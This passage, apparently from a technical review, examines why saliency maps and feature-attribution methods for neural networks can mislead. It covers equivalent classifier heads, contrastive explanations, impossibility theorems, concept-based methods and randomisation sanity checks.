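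Further training would not remove the alteration, because the loss does not depend on the added amount. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could publish a network altered this way and that users would struggle to notice, because its outputs are the same as the original's.

### Why ordinary maps still look sensible

People don't normally add such a function, so the size of the shared part of the class weights after ordinary training matters. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) shows that if training takes very small gradient steps, the sum of the class weights for each feature keeps its random starting value. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, makes this sum fall exponentially towards zero. The paper's measurements on VGG-16 closely matched the prediction.

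The starting value is usually small, because the average of 1,000 independent random weights centred on zero is typically about a thirtieth the size of a single weight. The shared vector should therefore have little effect on the map in networks trained by plain gradient descent.

Other trained heads can have a large shared vector. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, subtracted the average weight vector from the output heads of language models before rounding the weights to 4 bits. For XGLM-1.7B, this reduced the rounding's effect on the predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, from 2.13 to 0.14, which suggests that the shared vector was substantial. Some language models, such as Gemma 4, pass their scores through a curved function before softmax, so shifting all the scores equally before that function does change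 the predictions.

Srinivas and Fleuret offer another reason why score gradients look meaningful. One can read exp(Sₖ(x)) as an unnormalised density that measures how typical the image x is of class k. The gradient then shows how to make the image more typical of class k, rather than what separates that class from others.

To test this idea, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 whose implied densities fitted real images better or worse than usual. They then used each version's gradients to choose the least relevant pixels and removed those pixels from the inputs of one ordinary network. That network stayed more accurate when the gradients came from the better-fitting version than when they came from the network itself. However, the better-fitting version classified only 72.2 per cent of images correctly, compared with 78.0 per cent for the ordinary network.

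### The grid pointing game

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, measured how much the head matters in practice. They froze the backbone, which is everything before the head, and trained new heads on its features. Their backbones were ResNet-50s and vision transformers, pre-trained in several ways:

- with class labels
- with MoCo, BYOL or DINO, which learn from images without labels
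- with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions

They also used B-cos networks, which have their own explanation method and scale each layer's weighted sums by how closely the input aligns with the weights. The attribution methods included LRP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME, and, for transformers, rollout and the method of Chefer and colleagues.

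Their main measure was the grid pointing game. They arranged nine images of different classes, each of which the network classified correctly and confidently, in a 3 by 3 grid. For each class, the score is

L = positive attribution in that class's cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

A map that marks only the right cell scores 100 per cent, and a uniform map scores 11.1 per cent.

Gairola and colleagues built two heads that differed only by a vector shared across all classes. The two heads gave the same probabilities for every image, but their LRP maps for the class "bighorn" scored 65.7 and 11.9 per cent.

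### Training with binary cross-entropy

Heads are usually trained with cross-entropy, −log P for the correct class, which depends only on the softmax probabilities. Binary cross-entropy instead treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With σ(S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−S)) and correct class c, the loss is

−log σ(S_c) − Σ over j ≠ c of log(1 − σ(Sⱼ))

Binary cross-entropy compares each score with zero instead of with the other scores. If class 1 is correct in the two-class example, cross-entropy is 0.31 for both heads, while binary cross-entropy is 1.44 for the original head and 2.18 for the shifted one. The two heads are therefore no longer equivalent in training. A feature that raises the scores of wrong classes increases the loss, so training favours features specific to one class.

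The table shows the grid scores of LRP maps, in per cent, for linear heads on standard ResNet-50s.

| Pre-training | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 9 | 32 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 |
| MoCo | 50 | 80 |
| DINO | 52 | 92 |

Accuracy hardly changed, falling by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for MoCo, BYOL and DINO and rising by 0.1 for the backbone trained with labels. Integrated Gradients and LIME also gave better-localised maps with binary cross-entropy.

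Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the head is trained affects explanations more than the pre-training scheme does. The LRP scores do not clearly support this. Changing the loss raised them by at most 40 points, while the scores for heads trained with binary cross-entropy differed by 60 points between pre-training schemes.

It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from removing the freedom to shift, an explanation that Gairola and colleagues present as a hypothesis. They trained their heads without weight decay and with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update separately, so the sum of the class weights could drift. But binary cross-entropy also produces a head that makes somewhat different predictions, perhaps from different features. Subtracting the average class weight from the cross-entropy heads would separate the two effects, because it removes the shift without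 changing their predictions.

On standard ResNet-50s pre-trained without labels, the new loss did not reliably improve Grad-CAM or gradient times input, and results for Guided Backpropagation were mixed. For vision transformers, the method of Chefer and colleagues gained 4.4 to 15.7 points and rollout gained 0.4 to 4.8. Rollout only multiplies attention weights from the frozen backbone, so a new head cannot change its map of a given image. Its gains must come from something else, possibly the test images, which Gairola and colleagues selected separately for each model. Gains of a few points for other methods are therefore weak evidence that the new loss improves their maps.

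Heads with more layers gave further gains if they used B-cos layers. With Integrated Gradients on standard ResNet-50s, replacing a linear head with a three-layer B-cos head had these effects:

| Pre-training | Accuracy (per cent) | Grid score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 69.3 to 72.1 | 83 to 85 |
| MoCo | 66.9 to 71.3 | 69 to 83 |
| DINO | 70.6 to 73.1 | 70 to 89 |

Gairola and colleagues suggest that a head with several layers can separate classes that share features in the backbone. Ordinary multi-layer heads also raised accuracy, but they often lowered the grid score on ImageNet. On COCO and VOC, where one photograph can contain several labelled objects, these heads generally increased the share of attribution inside the objects' boxes, with Grad-CAM again an exception.

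### Explaining a contrast

One can also avoid the ambiguity without retraining by explaining a quantity that stays the same when every class score shifts by the same amount. The simplest such quantity is the difference between two class scores, S_a − S_b, which equals log(P_a / P_b). *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as replacing the question "Why P?" with "Why P, rather than Q?"

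The log-probability of a class gives a contrast with all the other classes at once. Its gradient is

∇log P_a = (1 − P_a) · (∇S_a − Σ over s ≠ a of αₛ ∇Sₛ), where αₛ = Pₛ / (1 − P_a)

The weights αₛ add up to 1, so the class is compared mostly with its closest rivals. In the two-class example, gradient times input for log P₁ is 0.27 × (2, −1), or about (0.54, −0.27), with either head.

The factor 1 − P_a makes the gradient vanish as the network becomes certain, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can then dominate it. The log-odds, log(P_a / (1 − P_a)), has the same gradient without this factor. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recommends using the log-odds in the related task of tracing a language model's answers to its training data, because it preserves the signal from confident predictions.

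Wang and Wang proposed the weighted contrast for image classifiers in 2022. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments with a VGG-16 trained to recognise 200 bird species. They chose photographs for which the network's second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. Grad-CAM maps of the two leading class scores looked much alike, while the contrastive maps were almost opposites.

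They then kept only the regions with positive attribution for the second choice and blurred the rest. The second choice's average share of the two leading classes' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with the ordinary map and to 0.76 with the contrastive one. This favours the contrastive map, but the test measures the same contrast that the map explains. When Eriksson and colleagues changed pixels in the direction of each explanation, following the ordinary gradient raised the class score most clearly, and following the contrastive one raised the probability and accuracy.

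They also found that subtracting the average score of the other classes hardly changed the maps, as expected if the shared vector is small, which it should be after ordinary gradient descent. The contrast with the closest rivals changes the map by showing what separates the class from those rivals, rather than by removing the shared vector.

Suppose fur adds 4 to the scores of both "terrier" and "spaniel" and nothing to "car". Fur then gets an attribution of 0 in an explanation of why the network predicted "terrier" rather than "spaniel", but 4 in an explanation of "terrier" rather than "car". If the network splits nearly all the probability between the two dogs, the log-odds explanation also gives fur an attribution near 0, although without fur the network might not have recognised a dog. Someone checking for confusion between breeds would want this result, but it could mislead someone who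 wants to know what the network recognised.

Recent methods explain different quantities. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) divides the difference between two class scores among concepts extracted from the network. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains a language model's scores before softmax and acknowledges that this approach misses components that work by suppressing an answer.

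### Does better localisation show better faithfulness?

The two equivalent heads produce probabilities that depend on the image in exactly the same way, so the gap between their grid scores, 65.7 and 11.9 per cent, cannot reflect a difference in what the predictions depend on. Both maps may be faithful to the class scores they explain, but they cannot both be right as explanations of the prediction, and the grid score does not establish that the better-localised map is the right one.

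Even within a single network, a faithful map can get a low localization score. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) note in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that a class score depends on every cell in the grid. If two cells contain different breeds of dog, features of one may raise the class score for the other, and a faithful map would then mark both.

DiFull is a stricter test that gives each cell its own head and blocks any influence from the other cells. Two of the four cells contained the same class. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer localised well in the ordinary grid game, but in DiFull it marked both copies of the class, although only one could affect the score. Gradient-based maps at the pixels localised poorly in the grid game and almost perfectly in DiFull. DiFull detects attributions to regions that cannot affect the score, but it cannot show whether a map is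 right within the correct cell.

Removing pixels is a more direct test of faithfulness. Gairola and colleagues removed the least important pixels first and measured how much confidence each network kept. A network may stay confident because the removed pixels were unimportant, as the map indicated, or because it is robust to missing pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret could separate these explanations because they tested every set of gradients on the same network. Gairola and colleagues could not, because they tested each head with its own maps. On standard backbones, only LRP did consistently better with binary cross-entropy, and results for the other methods were mixed.

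## What a map over input features cannot show

Choosing a method that suits the network, or explaining a contrast instead of a single class score, avoids some of the problems described so far. Other problems come from the format of a map, because one number per input feature is too little to answer some questions, whatever the architecture.

### Weights, biases and one number per feature

Near any one input, a ReLU network computes a linear function, w·x + b. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider two properties that a map of such a function might have:

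- Weak dependence on the input means that the map stays the same throughout one linear piece of the function, because it depends only on that piece's w and b.
- Completeness, in a broader sense than usual, means that someone who knows the input and the map can work out the output.

"Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization" proves that no method can guarantee both completeness, which means that the map and the input determine the output, and weak dependence, which means that the map is the same for every input within a linear piece. With D input features, a linear piece has D weights and one bias, but the map has only D numbers, so two different pieces must share a map. (This assumes that the map changes continuously with the weights and the bias. Otherwise, one number could encode two by interleaving their digits.) By weak dependence, the two pieces share this map at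 every input, but their outputs differ at some inputs, so the map and the input can't determine the output. For example, 2x + 1 and 2x + 3 both have a gradient of 2, but at x = 1 their outputs are 3 and 5.

A baseline removes the conflict only if it lies in the same linear piece as the input, where the bias cancels. The conflict doesn't arise in a network without biases.

The gradient has weak dependence but not completeness, and Integrated Gradients has completeness but not weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret show the effect with a function that has two main pieces:

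f = x₁ + 3x₂ if both inputs are at most 1

f = 3x₁ + x₂ if both inputs are above 1

The function f is 0 everywhere else. A quarter of the path from the baseline (0, 0) to (4, 4) lies in the first piece. The average slope for x₁ is therefore ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2.5, and its attribution is 4 × 2.5 = 10.

| Input | Part of the path in the first piece | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
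| (1.5, 1.5) | 2/3 | (2.5, 3.5) | (3, 1) |
| (2, 2) | 1/2 | (4, 4) | (3, 1) |
| (4, 4) | 1/4 | (10, 6) | (3, 1) |

All three inputs lie in the second piece, where a small change in x₁ has three times the effect of the same change in x₂. Yet Integrated Gradients ranks x₂ first at (1.5, 1.5) and x₁ first at (4, 4). Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive, but it is a fault only if the attributions are meant to measure sensitivity. The attributions at (1.5, 1.5), 2.5 for x₁ and 3.5 for x₂, correctly explain how the output rose from 0 to 6 along the path to that point, because x₂ had the steeper slope for two-thirds of the path. A heat map doesn't show whether its values measure sensitivity or each feature's contribution to the change in output.

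Srinivas and Fleuret's own solution is to attribute part of the output to the biases. For any ReLU network,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

where the second sum runs over every bias in the network. They call the input gradients and the bias terms together the full-gradients. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose gradient vanishes above x = 1, has two biases, both equal to 1. At x = 0.5, the input contributes 0.5, the outer bias 1 and the inner bias −1, which add up to the output of 0.5. At x = 2, the input and the inner bias contribute nothing and the outer bias contributes the whole output of 1. No baseline is necessary.

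In practical networks, the running averages in batch normalisation layers also act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that these are often much larger than the explicit biases. For activation functions other than ReLU, they treat the part of the output that the local slope does not account for as a further bias.

Full-gradients have both properties because they contain more numbers than a map. To turn them into a map, Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values, rescale the terms from each convolutional channel, enlarge them to the size of the input image and add them up. The resulting map, FullGrad, has one number per pixel, and Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that it can't have both properties.

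FullGrad did best in its inventors' tests, one of which removed the least important pixels from ImageNet photographs. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) used tests that add or remove the most important pixels first. In its main comparison, FullGrad did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks and both image datasets. FullGrad's full decomposition is exact because it keeps the bias terms, but that doesn't make the map a better guide to which pixels are important.

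### Inputs that matter only together

Attributions also do not show how features combine. Suppose two features are each present (1) or absent (0), and both are present in the input. The table gives the output of four functions for each combination. All four output 0 at the baseline, where both features are absent.

| Function | Only x₁ present | Only x₂ present | Both present | Integrated Gradients and Shapley values |
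|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

In the first function, neither feature has any effect alone. In the second, each contributes half regardless of the other, and in the third, either alone is enough for an output of 1. The attributions are the same for all three. This is correct because the features play symmetrical roles and must share an output of 1 equally. But someone who reads "0.5" as "this feature alone accounts for half the score" would be right only about the second function. In the fourth, each feature cancels the other's effect, so both get zero, although removing either would change the output from 0 to 1.

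Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, does distinguish the first three functions, giving (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). But the first pair adds up to twice the output, and the last makes both features look irrelevant even though the output depends entirely on having at least one of them.

Many features in an image can substitute for one another. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a bicycle, which remains recognisable without any single pixel but becomes much harder to recognise without a wheel. The wheel's importance can't be worked out from the individual importance of its pixels. Reporting every interaction is also impractical, because an image with 150,528 input values has about 11 billion pairs, before counting larger groups. Networks that compare two inputs have the same problem with pairs of features from different inputs.

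### Inferring what the model would do nearby

People often use attributions to answer "what if" questions, such as whether a higher income would have improved an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether a classifier depends on a watermark. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large group of methods can't answer such questions reliably. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

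- Completeness here has its usual meaning, that the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline inputs.
- Linearity applies when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. Each feature must then get the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range the question is about, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the model could be any of a rich set of functions. Whatever behaviour one wants to test for within the range, the set must include models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

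Now suppose someone uses the attributions to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with a feature and that it falls. Let specificity be the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model. Then for any decision rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attributions improves on guessing.

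A single feature is enough to show why. Let its value be 1 and its baseline 0, and ask how the output behaves between 0.8 and 1.2. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), which depends on the function at only two points. Take three functions that are all 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1:

- The first is f(x) = x, which rises between 0.8 and 1.2.
- The second climbs steeply to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls as 2 − x.
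- The third climbs to 1 at x = 0.8 and then stays flat.

All three get an attribution of 1. Conversely, lowering f(0) to −4 without changing the function near x = 1 raises the attribution to 5. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The theorem as stated doesn't cover this case, because a criterion is either applied or dropped and so has only two values. But the fourth function in the table of interactions shows that the inference can still fail.

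The theorem concerns the worst case among all the models in the set, so attributions might still work for the networks that training usually produces. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested two tasks on 20 examples per network. The tasks were to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. The feature could move by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction.

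SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is limited because these tests treated each pixel as a separate feature and sampled only ten pixels, whereas people usually look at regions of a map. The theorem, however, extends to groups of features.

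Switching to another complete and linear method is unlikely to help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

There are three ways around this result. First, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. Second, if the model is linear, all the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover its behaviour. Third, one can change the feature and run the model again. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a 1 per cent change in the output more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms, if the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this is practical only for someone who already has a specific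 question. They therefore recommend defining the task first and then choosing a method for it.

### Rankings that change with retraining

So far the model has stayed fixed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when someone trains the same kind of model again and two of its features are strongly correlated. One training run may rely mostly on the first feature and another mostly on the second, with equally good predictions. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, and ask for a ranking of features with three qualities:

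- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose model A gives more importance to income than to debt, and model B does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of these features above the other. If it puts income first, stability requires the same order for model B, which makes the ranking unfaithful to that model. Putting debt first would make it unfaithful to model A.

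Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer in Lean, as part of a set of 305 theorems. The main theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. While translating the work into Lean, they also found two inconsistencies in the assumptions behind their further results.

The theorem's practical importance depends on how often trained models disagree. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models made of decision trees. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking in 48 per cent of comparisons between models. Among 20 small neural networks, 380 of the 435 pairs of features swapped places more than 10 per cent of the time. Most of this disagreement came from the networks rather than from SHAP's random sampling, because the number fell to 47 pairs when they repeated the sampling on a single network.

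The theorem allows a ranking of features to be both faithful and complete for a single network. The problem arises when someone treats that ranking as a fact about the task, such as which measurement matters most for diagnosing cancer. The theorem also has limited bearing on photographs, even though neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. It concerns rankings of fixed features by their overall importance, and a given pixel position rarely shows the same thing from one photograph to the next.

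One option is to allow ties. Caraker and colleagues average the attributions of many models, so that interchangeable features get about the same importance. This can take many training runs. Even when each average covered 25 models, rankings of the two tumour measurements still disagreed 30 per cent of the time. The average also describes the training procedure rather than the model in use.

### Where, but not what

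Even a map without these problems shows only which parts of an input matter to the network's output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that this doesn't tell anyone what the network does with those parts. It shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

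The maps in that example are barely class-specific, which a better method might correct. But even a map that marked the dog's head only for "husky" would not show whether the network used, for example, the head's colour or its shape. A participant in *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), an interview study about identifying birds with AI, asked about a highlighted region, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?"

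Some properties, such as the sepia tone of a photograph, have no location. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as a general limit of saliency maps. In its user study, LRP maps helped participants learn which features a network was sensitive to, but participants still predicted the network's answers to new images with only 60.7 per cent accuracy.

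Rudin also argues that no explanation of a black box can be entirely faithful, because such an explanation would be equivalent to the model and make the model unnecessary. This is a good argument against treating a simple substitute model as a description of the original. She notes that a substitute could match a crime-prediction model's outputs by using race, even if the original used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The argument is weaker against more limited explanations, such as a gradient, which describes only the slope of the model's output.

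Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, try to show what a network detects in the regions a map highlights. Their method, CRP, works like LRP until it reaches a chosen hidden layer. There it keeps the relevance of one channel, sets that of all the others to zero, and continues to the pixels. This gives one map per channel, and the maps add up to the ordinary LRP map. To show what a channel responds to, CRP displays the images for which that channel had the most relevance. Images chosen by activation alone could show features that the channel detects but the network doesn't use for the class.

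In one example, four channels of VGG-16 responded to the buttons in pictures of laptops and remote controls. For the class "remote control", the two channels that represented round buttons had positive relevance, and one that represented keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. An ordinary map adds these channels together, so it can show only that the buttons mattered.

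Achtibat and colleagues tested whether this helps people. They trained one classifier to rely on a thick black border around the image and another not to, and recruited 25 people online for each explanation method. The participants knew about the border and judged from the explanations whether it had influenced the prediction. Guessing would give 50 per cent in both columns.

| Explanation | Correct when the border had an influence (per cent) | Correct when it had none (per cent) |
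|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |

People who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77 per cent, but did no better than chance. Those who saw CRP rated its explanations the least clear. The result is strong evidence that example images help with this task, but the task was easy in one respect because participants knew which fault to look for. Even with CRP, participants blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no influence.

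CRP also relies on people to name concepts, and a channel may represent more than one. For example, a channel that detected watermark lettering in pictures of safes also detected a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs. Because CRP uses LRP's backward rules, it has their faults too, including the loss of information from later layers under the z-plus rule.

ConEx assigns the names automatically. A language model proposes attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a second model finds them in photographs. ConEx represents each attribute by the difference between the network's average activations for image segments that show it and for segments that show other attributes. It combines this difference with LRP to draw a map for each attribute. In a study, 58 participants saw a highlighted concept and chose the matching explanation from five options. They were right 72.1 per cent of the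 time with ConEx, compared with 58.5 and 34.3 per cent for two earlier concept methods.

Testing whether people recognise the concepts doesn't show whether the network uses them. Elisha and colleagues weight each concept in the final map by blanking out its region and measuring how far the class probability falls. But blanking out a yellow beak removes both its shape and its colour, so the fall in probability can't show which mattered. The maps also work only for convolutional networks, and they can't include a property that the language model doesn't propose.

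### Models built to be explained

Rudin recommends that people stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models they can follow directly. She disputes that this must reduce accuracy. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, requires more than 130 factors, and she reports that three rules based on age and past crimes are equally accurate. This is strong evidence that simple models can be as accurate on data with a few meaningful columns, but weaker evidence for images and text, where she agrees that deep learning has large advantages and that interpretability is harder to define.

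Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the argument to language models. They argue that post-hoc methods are unreliable because ordinary training never requires a network to have the structure that an explanation assumes. As an alternative, their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that learns to fill in masked words.

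The first is a layer of named concepts between the transformer and the output. The score of each possible next token y is exactly a sum,

S_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is a remainder that no concept accounts for. The concept labels come from an automatic system that sorted text into more than 33,000 concepts. The second difference concerns the removal of words. Because the model sees masked words throughout its training, masking a word to measure its effect does not produce an unfamiliar kind of input, as greying out part of a photograph can.

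According to Madsen and colleagues, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the loss did not grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This weakens the claim that making a model interpretable must greatly reduce its performance, at least at this size.

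Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are narrower than the word "interpretable" may suggest. The guarantees cover correct answers to specified questions, not an understanding of every part of the network. The sum shows exactly how the concepts produced a score, but not how the transformer arrived at the concepts from the text. A concept's name may also be incomplete. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. Masking one word at a time is a form of occlusion, so if either of two words is enough to produce the output, both can appear irrelevant.

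Building a new model also doesn't help someone who has to examine an existing one. Critics of post-hoc explanation accept that it has some uses there, and their examples concern location, which a map can show. Rudin says that saliency maps can show which part of an image a classifier leaves out. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) calls such maps seriously flawed as explanations, but notes that they sometimes reveal that a network misclassified an object because it relied on a completely different part of the image.

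A map can also suggest a possible fault to test. When an LRP map for a photograph of a safe highlighted a watermark, Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to find the channels responsible and switched off the 20 most relevant ones in turn. This changed the network's confidence but showed that the watermark was not decisive for recognising the safe, which the map alone could not establish.

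## Randomising weights and labels

A map can help find faults in a classifier only if it depends on that classifier. Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests of this, each of which destroys something the network learned and then checks whether the map changes. A map that stays the same cannot reflect what the network learned, however convincing it looks.

Visual inspection of a saliency map cannot replace these tests. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. It also marked parts of objects that a classifier could plausibly rely on, so a viewer could easily mistake it for an explanation of the predicted class.

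### Removing what the network learned

The first test randomises the network's weights. The cascading version replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers and recomputes the map, then repeats this for each earlier layer in turn, back to the first. By the end, the network has its original architecture but none of its trained weights. Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the others as trained, which shows how much a map depends on that layer.

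Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. Each step randomised a whole block of layers, including the biases and the batch normalisation variables. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with its extreme values cut off. Weights from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

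The second test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trains a new network of the same architecture on them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that networks can memorise completely random labels, which makes this test possible. Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks until the networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. The test then compares their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

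If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, retrained the network and got the same map, the map would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

A network trained on shuffled labels still learns from the images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) prove in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that its weights line up with the main directions in which the images vary. They also found that such a network learns a later task faster than an untrained one. If its maps partly resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the resemblance may therefore come from image statistics that both networks learned.

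### Measuring how much a map changes

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps before and after randomisation with four measures.

| Measure | What it compares | What a high value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of absolute values | order of the pixels by size of attribution | the same pixels stand out, whatever their sign |
| Rank correlation of signed values | order of the pixels from most negative to most positive | the same pixels count for and against the class |
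| Structural similarity index (SSIM) | brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows | the maps look alike locally |
| Histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) | directions of edges in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels | the maps contain the same outlines |

They used SSIM and HOG only for the ImageNet photographs, because these measures suit natural images better than small digits and clothes.

To find out what counts as a low value, they compared real maps with random noise and noise maps with each other. Nearly all the results were within 0.005 of zero, and the highest was 0.078, for HOG. Because noise contains nothing of the photograph, these comparisons don't show how similar two maps would be if they shared only a copy of the input.

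### Which maps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps both changed as the weights became random, but the result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure of similarity. By SSIM, Grad-CAM maps stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backpropagation maps did, perhaps because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and have few details that could differ.

The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed on any network or dataset. Adebayo and colleagues also applied Guided Backpropagation to an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, and the maps from the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable. The theory of Nie and colleagues predicts this, because the method partly copies the image.

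Integrated Gradients and gradient times input produced maps of a junco, a small bird, in which the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks had random weights. The maps also remained similar by rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and HOG. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps still marked the same pixels, but whether each pixel counted for or against the class had become arbitrary.

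Randomising one layer at a time gave similar results. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, whichever layer was randomised, and those from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input kept the structure of the image.

Shuffling the labels substantially changed the gradient and SmoothGrad maps and made Grad-CAM's maps more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation's maps did change visibly in this test, but they still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input again kept the digit's shape, though many signs changed. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had only memorised random labels.

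*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) concludes that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the tests and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. It advises against using failing methods for tasks such as debugging a model or finding outliers in its data. These conclusions are provisional, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the kind of images.

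### Multiplying by the input redraws it

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both multiply a quantity that depends on the network by the pixel's brightness, which is independent of the network. The table shows the effect on four pixels.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 1 | −1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient, random network | −4 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
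| Gradient times input, trained network | 9 | −7.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, random network | −36 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

The absolute values of the two gradients have a rank correlation of −0.8. Multiplying the gradients by the brightness raises this correlation to 1, because both maps then rank the pixels from brightest to darkest. With the signs included, the correlation between the two products is −0.8.

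This effect led to a dispute about the first version of the tests. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had reported in the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that random and trained networks give similar explanations. For each dataset, they averaged the rank correlation of absolute values over 200 images.

*A Note about*, a reply by Sundararajan and Taly (2018), examined the result for Integrated Gradients on MNIST. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives these pixels an attribution of zero for every network, and the shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Two vectors have a correlation above 0.8 even if they share zeros in only half their places and have random positive numbers in the rest.

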